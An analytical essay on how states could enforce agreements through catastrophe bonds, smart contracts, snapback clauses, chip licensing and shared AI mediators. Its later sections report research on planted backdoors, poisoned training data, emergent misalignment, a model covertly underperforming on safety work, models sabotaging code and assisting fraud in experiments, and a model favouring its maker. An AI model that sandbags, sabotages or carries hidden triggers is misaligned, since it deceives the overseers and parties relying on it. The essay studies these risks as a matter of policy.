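Jamaica received a further $150 million from a catastrophe bond. Investors in such a bond pay in advance and lose their money if a sufficiently strong storm strikes, so they have no opportunity to refuse payment afterwards. The World Bank (2025), which issued the bond, reports that an outside firm checked Melissa's path and central pressure against the terms and found that the full amount was due.

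The weakness of parametric insurance is that the measurement it pays on may not reflect the harm. When Hurricane Beryl hit Jamaica in 2024, the same bond paid nothing because the pressure was one or two millibars too high in one or two zones, according to Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024). CCRIF, which uses a different formula, paid $26.6 million for that storm. The Bahamas received nothing for Melissa because the modelled losses there stayed below the attachment points, the loss levels at which payouts begin, according to CCRIF's *Tropical Cyclone Melissa* (2025).

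Jamaica bought a larger bond in May 2026. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a grid of 19 boxes on the map, each with its own pressure threshold. If a storm crosses a box with a pressure below the threshold, Jamaica receives between 30 and 100 percent of $200 million, depending on how low the pressure is. This makes the payout more gradual once the pressure is below the threshold, but crossing the threshold still triggers $60 million at once. Certainty is expensive even when nobody disputes the facts, because investors earn a margin of 6.75 percent, or $13.5 million a year, while the expected payout is only about $5 million a year.

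NOAA gains nothing from a payment to Jamaica, Jamaica cannot cause a hurricane to collect the money, and nobody has to admit wrongdoing. Treaties rarely offer such good conditions. In a fishing treaty, for example, the government that owes a penalty may also be the one that reports the catch, so it would have a strong reason to dispute the figures and keep its money.

### Deposits and smart contracts

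One solution is escrow, in which a neutral party holds money until certain conditions are met. Iran and the United States used it to end their hostage crisis in January 1981, when neither believed the other's promises. The United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England under the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the money could be released, and much of it went to settle Iran's debts to banks.

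A smart contract is a program that can replace the neutral bank. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single owner can alter it. The program can hold digital money and release it according to its code. For mackerel, each of the seven parties could deposit money at the start of the season, and the program would divide a party's deposit among the others if its catch exceeded its quota.

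The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating. Let *G* be the gain from overfishing, *d* the chance that the program takes the deposit of a party that cheats, and *f* the chance that it wrongly takes the deposit of one that doesn't. Cheating then raises the expected loss by *d* − *f* times the deposit, so the deposit must exceed

*G* / (*d* − *f*)

If overfishing would bring in $30 million, *d* is 60 percent and *f* is 5 percent, each party has to deposit about $55 million. An honest party would lose an average of $2.7 million a year to false alarms. The governments of mackerel-fishing countries could afford this, especially if the program took only part of the deposit for a small violation. But no government could deposit enough to make up for an invasion.

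A smart contract also controls only what is recorded on its blockchain. It can transfer a digital certificate for port access, but a harbourmaster still has to honour the certificate. Dollar deposits have a similar problem, because dollars on a blockchain are usually stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to exchange for real dollars and can often freeze. In August 2022 the American company Circle froze its tokens at addresses that the US government had just sanctioned. China would be unlikely to consider a deposit in such tokens safe from the US government.

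The weakest point is usually the oracle, the source that supplies an automated contract with information about events in the world. In March 2025, users of the betting site Polymarket had staked about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Ukraine had not agreed to one, but the holders of a digital token, whose vote served as the oracle, decided that it had. A single holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. The program worked as written and paid the wrong people. Polymarket conceded that the result went against its own guidance but gave no refunds.

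A treaty could use several oracles, but the result would then depend on how the program combines their reports. If five sources put a loss at 100 and a corrupt sixth reports 700, the average doubles to 200, while the median stays at 100. CCRIF can safely use an average because nobody is trying to deceive it. Rival states would do better with the median, because someone would have to corrupt about half of the sources to push it to an arbitrary value. The median doesn't help if all the sources repeat the same false figure from a national fisheries ministry.

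Errors in the code are another danger. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts, and took about $60 million. Most of those running the Ethereum blockchain then agreed to rewrite its record and return the money. A large enough majority can therefore undo a supposedly unstoppable contract. States would probably want a waiting period and a panel of arbitrators for disputed cases, so people would still make the hardest decisions.

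### A penalty by default

A penalty can also be automatic in law. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Normally, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran if it broke the deal. Under the "snapback" clause in the Council's resolution 2231, however, a participant could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote.

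Russia and China voted for this arrangement, and the resolution passed unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in August 2025. On 19 September, four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Another attempt failed a week later. The UN Secretariat considers that the sanctions came back into force on 27 September.

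Russia and China say this never happened. They argued that the United States had undermined the deal by leaving it and that the three European countries had no right to use the clause. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes a June 2026 meeting at which Russia and China objected to holding the discussion at all and lost the vote on whether to hold it 11 to 2.

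Russia and China blocked the monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran, although they could not block the sanctions themselves in the Security Council. Appointing the experts who investigate violations requires consensus, so the Council had no expert panel for a year (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions committee had no chair either (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Russia claimed that resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025, leaving no legal basis for the panel. France replied that snapback had restored the older resolution, which requires a panel (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

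The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* says the snapback of UN sanctions cannot be blocked. No state can block it in the vote, but each government still decides whether its banks and customs officers will apply the sanctions.

The United States had already tried and failed to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal could not change this. Most of the Council disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The clause therefore had no effect in 2020 and a partial effect in 2025, depending on whether others accepted that the state using it had the right to do so.

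Software could have counted the 30 days and sent the notices, but it could not have resolved these disputes. A clearer trigger might have helped, such as a specific quantity of enriched uranium rather than one government's belief about another's conduct. A clause that renewed the panel of experts by default along with the sanctions might also have helped.

### Programs that read each other

Each agreement discussed so far relies on a penalty. In theory, states could do without penalties if each let a program act on its behalf and the programs could read each other's code. The following table shows a prisoner's dilemma between two fishing states, A and B, with A's payoff first in each cell.

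| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A overfishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by overfishing (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both overfish and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game so that each player submits a program that receives the other's code before it chooses. Suppose both states submit this one:

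*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, overfish.*

Each program detects that the other is identical, so both states hold back and get 3. If A submits any other program, hoping to get 5, B's program detects the difference and overfishes, which leaves A with at most 1. Neither state can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is stable even if they play only once. It also requires no goodwill, because each state's promise is conditional on the other's and both can see the conditions.

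The states would still have to bargain over which pair of programs to use, because different pairs share the gains differently. For example, they could also agree on programs that let B overfish a quarter of the time while A always holds back. B would then average 3.5 and A 2.25. This agreement is stable too, because A would get at most 1 by backing out.

Requiring identical code is also fragile. If two states both want to cooperate but one adds a blank line, both programs overfish. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program in 2019. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it holds back. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. If both states use this program, each simulation contains another simulation, but the chain ends after about 20 levels on average, and both hold back. A state that always overfishes against it would average only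 1.2 (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1), so it would still do worse than by cooperating.

The hardest practical requirement is proof that the code shown is the code that runs. A government could show a cooperative program and run another one. Attestation from a secure chip can help, but only if both sides trust the chip. The program must also control what the government does. If it orders Norway's fishing fleet to stay in port but the fisheries minister can overrule it, the other side can't be sure from the code that the fleet will stay there.

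The program's behaviour also has to be predictable. Two governments can easily check that they are running identical copies of a large language model, but that check doesn't let them predict its decisions. It would be safer to use the model to work out the terms and a short, readable program to carry them out.

### ARIA's attempt to build the tools

Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), may be the best-funded public effort in this area. It aims to let AI agents make secure contracts with one another without an intermediary. ARIA suggests that AI agents could have advantages over human negotiators, including the ability to read and simulate each other's code and to bind themselves credibly, for example by proving that they have given up some of their options.

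ARIA divides the work into four parts. An agent must first turn its user's vague wishes into a precise policy on what it may reveal or accept. It must then negotiate a common policy with the other side's agent. Next, it chooses or designs a security protocol to carry out that policy. Finally, it gives its user a short report that the user can check. ARIA expects to spend most of its effort on the negotiation and the protocols.

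The protocol step could be especially useful for states. Experts now take a long time to design a way for two parties to compare secrets, and ARIA wants agents to design one in seconds. ARIA distinguishes four levels of skill, from an agent that advises a human to one that discovers new cryptographic methods. A foreign ministry would probably want to go no further than the second level, at which an agent would combine only tools that experts had already approved.

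ARIA is also funding research on how an agent can tell whether a sensor reading is authentic or a factory made what it claims. Progress would help with oracles, though the funding is spread across many other problems too.

The programme will test its tools in a UK arena due to open in early 2027. According to ARIA, AI agents there will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run these organisations well, while others will earn rewards for breaking them. ARIA intends to score agents on both completing their tasks and following their security policies, since an agent could get a good deal by leaking its user's secrets.

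There is little to judge so far. ARIA has published an initial specification for the arena and funded 14 short projects between December 2025 and February 2026, on subjects such as verifiable supply-chain data and benchmarks for designing rules automatically. ARIA's list of completed projects gives their titles and mentions a day of presentations, but includes no measured results.

Even a successful arena would give governments only part of the evidence they need. The attackers will be competing for prize money, not working for an intelligence service with years to prepare, and the contracts are commercial ones that courts can enforce. ARIA also warns that early versions may leak information and that agents skilled in cryptography could collude against people.

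### Chips that refuse to run

Hardware could go further and prevent violations. For a treaty on AI development, the simplest proposal is offline licensing, which James Petrie described in 2024. A chip works only while it has a valid licence, a small file that a regulator signs for that chip. Each licence expires after a certain time or amount of use. The owner can load the file from a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection. If the owner breaks the rules, the regulator stops issuing licences, and the chips stop working when their existing licences expire.

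The length of the licence therefore determines how much computing a cheater can still do after being discovered. With 30-day licences, a regulator who discovers a violation on a random day has to wait another 15 days on average for the licence to expire. In that time, a site with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed could train about five models at the 10<sup>24</sup>-operation limit, the lowest in the AI treaty proposals. With one-day licences, it could complete only about a sixth of such a model. But if the regulator went on strike or lost the signing key, one-day licences would also shut down everyone's licensed computers within a day.

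*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper by Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes adding a separate processor that monitors the AI chip and can block work that breaks the rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both. The rules could, for example, limit the size of a training run, and the parties could update them as technology changes. Nobody has built a version that could withstand an attack by a determined state.

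Whoever holds the keys would have enormous power. If one government held them, it could switch off the AI systems that another country's banks, hospitals and army depend on. If each government held the keys to its own chips, the system would enforce nothing. The obvious compromise is to divide the keys, but its effect depends on how many signatures a licence needs. If five governments hold keys and a licence needs three signatures, any three of them can shut down another country's chips by refusing to sign. If a licence needs all five, any one government can.

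The alternative is to let chips run until three of the five keyholders sign an order to stop them. This prevents a shutdown through neglect, but a violator with three allies among the keyholders would be safe. The designers of snapback faced the same choice, between a penalty that a few governments can impose and one that a few can block. With chips, the outcome would be harder to ignore, because a stopped chip stays off whether or not Russia considers the order valid.

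Governments could also abuse the keys at home, for instance to cut off an opposition newspaper's computers, and updatable rules would make this easier. Hackers would have a single, very valuable target. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and that adding them would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. The risk is real, although Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so. A treaty could reduce it by confining the locks to new chips in the largest data centres and by guaranteeing that ordinary use of finished models continues during a dispute.

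### Giving an AI the weapons

None of these methods would stop an army. A much more radical proposal is to give AI systems control of enough weapons to enforce settlements between the great powers.

The proposal is meant to solve the commitment problem. The American states solved it among themselves by giving a federal government control over military force, but rival powers have never had an institution they all trusted with this. An AI might come with a much stronger guarantee of following a fixed set of rules forever than any human institution could give. The powers could jointly train it, inspect it and keep custody of it. They could start with small agreements and extend them as the system proved reliable.

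The earlier example of a disputed territory shows how strong the enforcer would have to be. Without one, B attacks now because A will soon be able to get 56 a year by fighting (70 percent of 80) and so will have no reason to keep a promise to take only 50. An enforcer that would fight on B's side if A cheated only has to reduce A's chance of winning to just below 62.5 percent, which makes war worth less than 50 to A. An AI with a modest share of the weapons could be enough to do this. A would then prefer to keep the deal, and so would B, which gets 50 from it rather than the 48 it could expect from attacking.

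Handing the weapons over also looks less dangerous than ordinary disarmament. If A and B have 100 missiles each and A gives up ten, B gains an advantage of 100 to 90. But if A gives the ten to an enforcer that will side with the victim of an attack, the balance remains 100 to 100. This holds only as long as the enforcer does what it is supposed to. If B secretly controls it, the balance becomes 110 to 90 in B's favor.

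Supporters accept that inspecting a model's parameters does not by itself reveal how it will behave, and that one side could subtly sabotage a jointly trained system. They reply that the parties don't need perfect verification, only an agreement that is better than the alternative. Much more capable AI systems might also be able to inspect each other in ways that people can't. But current evidence suggests that models can't be relied on to follow fixed rules. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, a deadline was enough to change the models' behaviour drastically.

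Another serious objection is that a settlement may come too late. AI good enough to enforce one would also change the balance of power quickly, so a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage within months may attack first. Supporters answer that higher stakes also create more pressure to negotiate. Both effects are plausible. The outcome depends on whether AI improves coordination faster than it increases the reward for acting first, and nobody has shown that it will.

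A similar plan failed when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan, which it proposed in 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority and stopped any country from vetoing punishments. The United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A trustworthy AI might make the order matter less, but both sides would first have to agree that it was trustworthy.

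An armed enforcer also needs to be right about the facts. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was false. An AI might judge such a warning better than a tired officer, or it might follow its rule and retaliate. A mistaken missile strike can't be reversed the way a mistaken payment can. An enforcer that could only block actions, for example by keeping missiles locked, would be much safer than one that could launch them.

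An enforcer that nobody can overpower could also be dangerous, because it would preserve whatever settlement the strongest states had reached when they set it up. If the AI systems that negotiated the settlement were loyal to the leaders of those states and not to their citizens, the leaders could divide the world's wealth among themselves and make the arrangement permanent. A settlement that expires, or that a large majority can revise, would reduce this risk. But it would also make the commitment weaker, since a rising power could wait for the settlement to expire or be revised.

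### Who can sign for a state

Software may carry out much of an agreement, but it can't make the agreement by itself. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out who can express a state's consent to be bound. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can do so because of their office. Others generally need full powers, a document that designates a person to represent the state. If someone without authority accepts a treaty, the acceptance has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. An AI delegate can therefore agree on a text with another delegate, but the text remains a draft until an authorised person accepts it.

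States can still authorise later changes in advance. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by the treaty. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, without further ratification. A mackerel treaty could give software a similar but narrower role. Ministers would sign the formula for each party's share and the range within which the software may adjust that share every year. Each parliament would then know, before voting on the treaty, the most its country could lose.

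## Would rival states trust the same AI system?

Rival states that want to share an AI mediator or inspector need to know that the model they are using is the one they agreed on, that it doesn't favour either side, and that it will behave in real use as it did in tests. Engineers have workable ways to establish a model's identity, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model is impartial or free of hidden faults.

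### Is it the model both sides approved?

Suppose Norway and Iceland choose an open-weight model to judge disputes over mackerel catches. Each downloads the files, computes their hash and compares it with the other's. If the hashes match, both have the same model. They should also hash the instructions, the settings and the software that runs the model, because changing one sentence in the instructions could change a ruling. A secure chip can then attest that a particular machine is running the approved version.

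Iceland can also check a ruling by giving the same evidence to its own copy. This works only if the same input always produces the same output, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that with current AI agents it often doesn't. Some of the variation is deliberate, and the two sides can remove it by starting from the same random number. The rest comes from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s together first. In a language model, the order of such additions can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling, and the tiny difference that results sometimes changes a word in the output.

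Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines showed in 2025 that software can prevent a model from giving different answers to the same prompt. They sent a large open model one prompt 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. After they made the software add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. Different types of chip may still round differently, so the two governments would need the same hardware.

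Both governments need the model's files. The leading American companies keep theirs secret, so the governments would have to use an open model. One government might still distrust that model because of where it was made. Kimi K2.6, for example, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the United States could inspect every file and still refuse to let it judge a dispute with China.

### Models that lean towards their makers' countries

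That refusal would have some basis. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested seven open models from American, French and Chinese developers on 79 short stories about conflicts between two countries. In one story, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace and is shot down. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers also swapped the countries' roles, so a model that judged only the conduct would favour neither. Their main results use the 31 stories for which the models usually answered the two questions consistently.

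They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers take a model that can already predict text and train it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers they want. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the model sides with China, so zero means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15, which is indistinguishable from neutral, to +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Those odds were about 77 to 1 when the other country was the United States, but only about 2 to 1 when it was Indonesia.

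Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it, while the fourth, Yi, moved slightly against it. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would match their maker's side about 6 percent of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. All seven models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a larger model that could explain its answer might do better than one forced to pick a side.

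The language of the question also matters. The French model, Mistral, disfavoured France when the researchers asked in English (−1.46) and favoured it when they asked in French (+0.45), though the size of the change is uncertain because Mistral rarely gave a usable answer in English. An earlier study, *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), collected 19,712 responses about disputes between the United States and China. The researchers asked the models about each proposition and its reverse, so that a model that agrees with everything would score as neutral. The developer's country, the language and the topic mattered about equally, and every model leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English. Bladon and Bent found the same shift in only five of their seven models, which could easily be chance.

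Many treaties have several official languages with equal legal force. An AI mediator could give one answer on the English text and another on the Chinese text, and each government would prefer the answer that suited it. The parties could run every case in all the official languages and send it to people whenever the answers differ.

Bias can also appear in which requests a model refuses. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares how models analyse the same conflict when the countries change, found that every model treated countries in tension or at war more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Some models refused the task, or rejected its premise, for only one of the two countries. A mediator that helps one government set out its legal case but refuses to help the other has taken a side, even if it expresses no opinion. In the older *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, models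 often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom.

A model may favour the company that made it. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, describes a test in which people asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, its maker, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Such favouritism would matter far more for a treaty that limits AI development than for a fishing treaty, because the model might have to judge whether its own maker had broken the rules.

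States could run their own name-swapping tests before adopting a model. They could exchange the countries' names in a few hundred past disputes and reject any model whose rulings change too often. This would catch crude favouritism, but a country's name also carries information about its past conduct. If a country has broken similar promises before, a model that rates its new promises as less reliable is using relevant evidence, and the country will call the model biased. No technical test can settle how much a government's past conduct should count.

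### Faults that tests miss

A model that passes every test of fairness may still have a fault that appears only later, partly because rare faults take many trials to find. If a fault appears at random in one decision out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, is much harder to find. If the trigger is six words in a certain order and each could be any of 10,000 common words, there are 10<sup>24</sup> possible triggers.

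In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody could find by testing the model's answers. For some simple kinds of model, inspecting all the parameters would not reveal it either. Testing therefore can't be guaranteed to find every backdoor, although the proof doesn't show that anyone can hide one this well in a large language model whose files both sides hold.

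Ordinary training can also make a model behave badly in unexpected ways. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that even harmless or unrelated training data has had this effect, and that the usual tests don't measure it adequately.

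Two results from autumn 2026 are especially relevant to states that would have to trust each other's training data. Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a small model trained on it. Getting such data past the screen took repeated attempts, but an intelligence service could make many. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found, also in small models, that poisoned data that does little by itself can create a hidden backdoor once clean data is added.

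The amount of bad data does not reliably predict how much damage it will do. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5 percent of the harmful examples led to misaligned answers up to 60 percent of the time, while training on a different 5 percent led to them only 20 percent of the time. Capping each government's share of the training data would therefore not limit that government's influence very well.

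Large commercial models can have faults that nobody intended. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16 percent when they were presented as research on making models more capable. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the drop, and the company did not find the exact cause.

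The same behaviour in a mediator would be very hard to notice. If the model had doubts about an arms deal, it might search less thoroughly for acceptable terms and report that none existed. The governments would see the same result as after an honest search. They could test for this by giving the model old negotiations with known solutions, but the test would work only if the model couldn't tell these from live ones.

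*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes experimental cases in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled material. These cases show that models can behave this way under particular conditions, but do not establish how often they do. Anthropic likewise cautions that its automated tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

States would also need to test the shared model together with each government's delegate, since it would have to deal with them all. SIPRI warns that agents which behave well separately may cause problems when they interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the American stock market. SIPRI proposes neutral test environments where models from different companies can interact. States could use one to rehearse a negotiation with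 the actual mediator and delegates before relying on them.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A government may distrust a model even when a domestic company supplies it and the government runs it on its own systems. The US Department of Defense had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. This label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

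In its memorandum, the Pentagon said it would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. It also said Anthropic could try to disable the model, or change how it behaves, during a military operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for the second claim. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left only "trust" as a reason to single out Anthropic, and on 27 August the judge ruled the designation unlawful.

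A month later, an appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on a parallel exclusion under a different law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges found ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. They relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into its models before delivery, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

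The exclusion that the appeals court upheld remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

This case supports only limited conclusions. The California judge concluded that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it and did not really fear sabotage. Officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and the government was discussing the use of the company's newer Mythos model. But the appeals court's reasoning would apply to any shared AI system. A fingerprint proves that a model hasn't changed since delivery, and a secure machine can keep the model's maker out, but neither shows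 what the maker trained into it. Judge Katsas described this remaining worry at the hearing by saying "The model is unpredictable," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

A foreign government would have at least as much reason to worry. It could also claim to distrust a model when it really objected to the ruling, and other governments would have trouble telling the difference.

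### Copies, votes and joint training

If each side runs its own copy of the agreed model, neither has to trust the other's machine. This works well for judging evidence that both may see, such as the weight of fish landed in a port. It doesn't suit a mediator that receives secrets from both sides, because each government's copy would need the other's secrets too and would have to run in secure hardware. Identical copies also have identical faults, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right.

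States could instead let several different models vote. Suppose three models each judge whether a state broke a rule, and each is wrong in 5 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong with probability

3 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>3</sup> = 0.00725

or about 0.7 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the other two models add nothing.

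The table shows what happens in between, when some of each model's errors are on cases that all the models get wrong and the rest are independent.

| Share of each model's errors that fool all of them | Wrong majority, three models | Wrong majority, nine models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| A quarter | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Half | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Adding models to a panel greatly reduces the effect of independent errors but not of shared ones. If half of each model's errors are shared, even a very large panel will be wrong in 2.5 percent of cases.

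Models trained on similar data probably fall nearer the bottom of the table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These results are hard to reconcile with independent errors, although they do not directly measure how often two models go wrong on the same case. Developers train on much of the same internet text, and many use other companies' models to produce training data. A false account of a border incident that appears on thousands of websites could mislead every model on the panel.

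National bias seems to come mostly from post-training, which differs between developers. Most of the models Bladon and Bent studied were close to neutral before that stage. A three-model panel with one American and one Chinese model might therefore expose each side's bias, but whoever chose the third model could decide the close cases. Arbitration has the same problem, and states usually deal with it by appointing one arbitrator each and choosing the chair together.

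The panel's error rates also depend on its voting rule. If a finding of guilt requires all three models to agree, and their errors are independent, the panel would make a false accusation in about one in 8,000 innocent cases. But it would also miss about 14 percent of real violations, up from 5 percent for a single model. That higher miss rate may be acceptable if the penalty is severe and inspectors will return next month.

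Rivals could also train a model together, so that neither has an advantage as its maker. They could start with an open model and share only the post-training, which uses far less data than pre-training and has more effect on national bias. Experts from each side would read every training example. This may not be enough, because the findings about poisoned data show that harmful data can look innocent and that a small amount can do a lot of damage. The starting model may also be biased. Bladon and Bent say that their test might have missed biases that were present before post-training.

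The two sides could train several versions of the system, each with different parts of the data left out, and compare how they behave. If leaving out one country's examples changed rulings on unrelated subjects, its rival would have reason to examine those examples more closely. These comparisons would make sabotage harder, but they might miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers never used. Each country could also learn something from joint training about how the other builds its models, which may be reason enough for both to refuse.

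Outside evaluators could follow a model from its training to its use. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it has given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Such access lets evaluators see training records and question staff, which reveals much more than testing a finished model.

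Each government would want its own evaluators stationed at the shared system's laboratory, much as arms inspectors live near the sites they watch. The hardest issue would be redaction, because if the host government can remove whatever it considers secret, the other side will suspect that something important is missing. Even permanent access to the laboratory doesn't give evaluators a reliable test for backdoors.

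A right of appeal to human judges would let states correct the errors they notice, but the judges could face far more appeals than there are errors. If the system makes 10,000 rulings a year and 5 percent are wrong, about 500 will need review. But the losing state has an incentive to appeal every time, so the judges could have 10,000 cases to hear. Charging the state that loses an appeal would reduce the number, and a random audit of rulings that nobody appealed could help find faults that hurt both sides. Appeals don't help when a decision can't be reversed, or when the mediator reports "no deal" and neither government knows that a deal was possible.

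### Better than what?

A shared AI system, like verification, only has to be better than the alternative, which may be a human inspector, a divided court or no agreement.

States already use human judges and arbitrators who are less impartial than one might expect, which lowers the standard an AI system would have to meet. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that judges at the International Court of Justice vote for their home country about 90 percent of the time when it is a party to the case. States know this and still use the court. If only one party has a judge of its own nationality on the bench, the other may appoint one. The tribunal that Iran and the United States set up after the hostage crisis had three members chosen by each side and three from other countries. In 1984, two of the Iranian arbitrators physically attacked a Swedish colleague whom they considered biased.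 The tribunal suspended its work for a few months, then resumed, and has since settled thousands of claims.

Rival states can work with judges they don't fully trust, as long as each side can see the bias and balance it. An AI system is easier to test for bias than a human judge, because it can be asked to decide the same case 1,000 times with the countries' names swapped. It also can't take a bribe or fear for its family, although a government may find other ways to corrupt it.

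But a shared model's errors could also do more damage than a human inspector's. Bribing an inspector compromises only that inspector's work, while a state that discovers a phrase that makes the model overlook violations can use it at every site until someone notices. For the same reason, bias matters more than random error. A judge who is wrong in 10 percent of cases, equally often for each side, may be more acceptable to both than one who is wrong in 5 percent of cases but always in favour of the same country.

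How much error a state can accept depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a mackerel agreement is worth $100 million a year to a country and each wrong ruling costs it $10 million. The country would still benefit if the system ruled wrongly against it nine times a year. Suppose instead that an arms agreement saves the same $100 million a year, but a hidden fault could let a rival win a war that costs the country $500 billion. The agreement is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault taking effect is below one in 5,000 a year. To show this by testing with 95 percent confidence, the two sides would need about 15,000 realistic simulations of a year's use without a failure.

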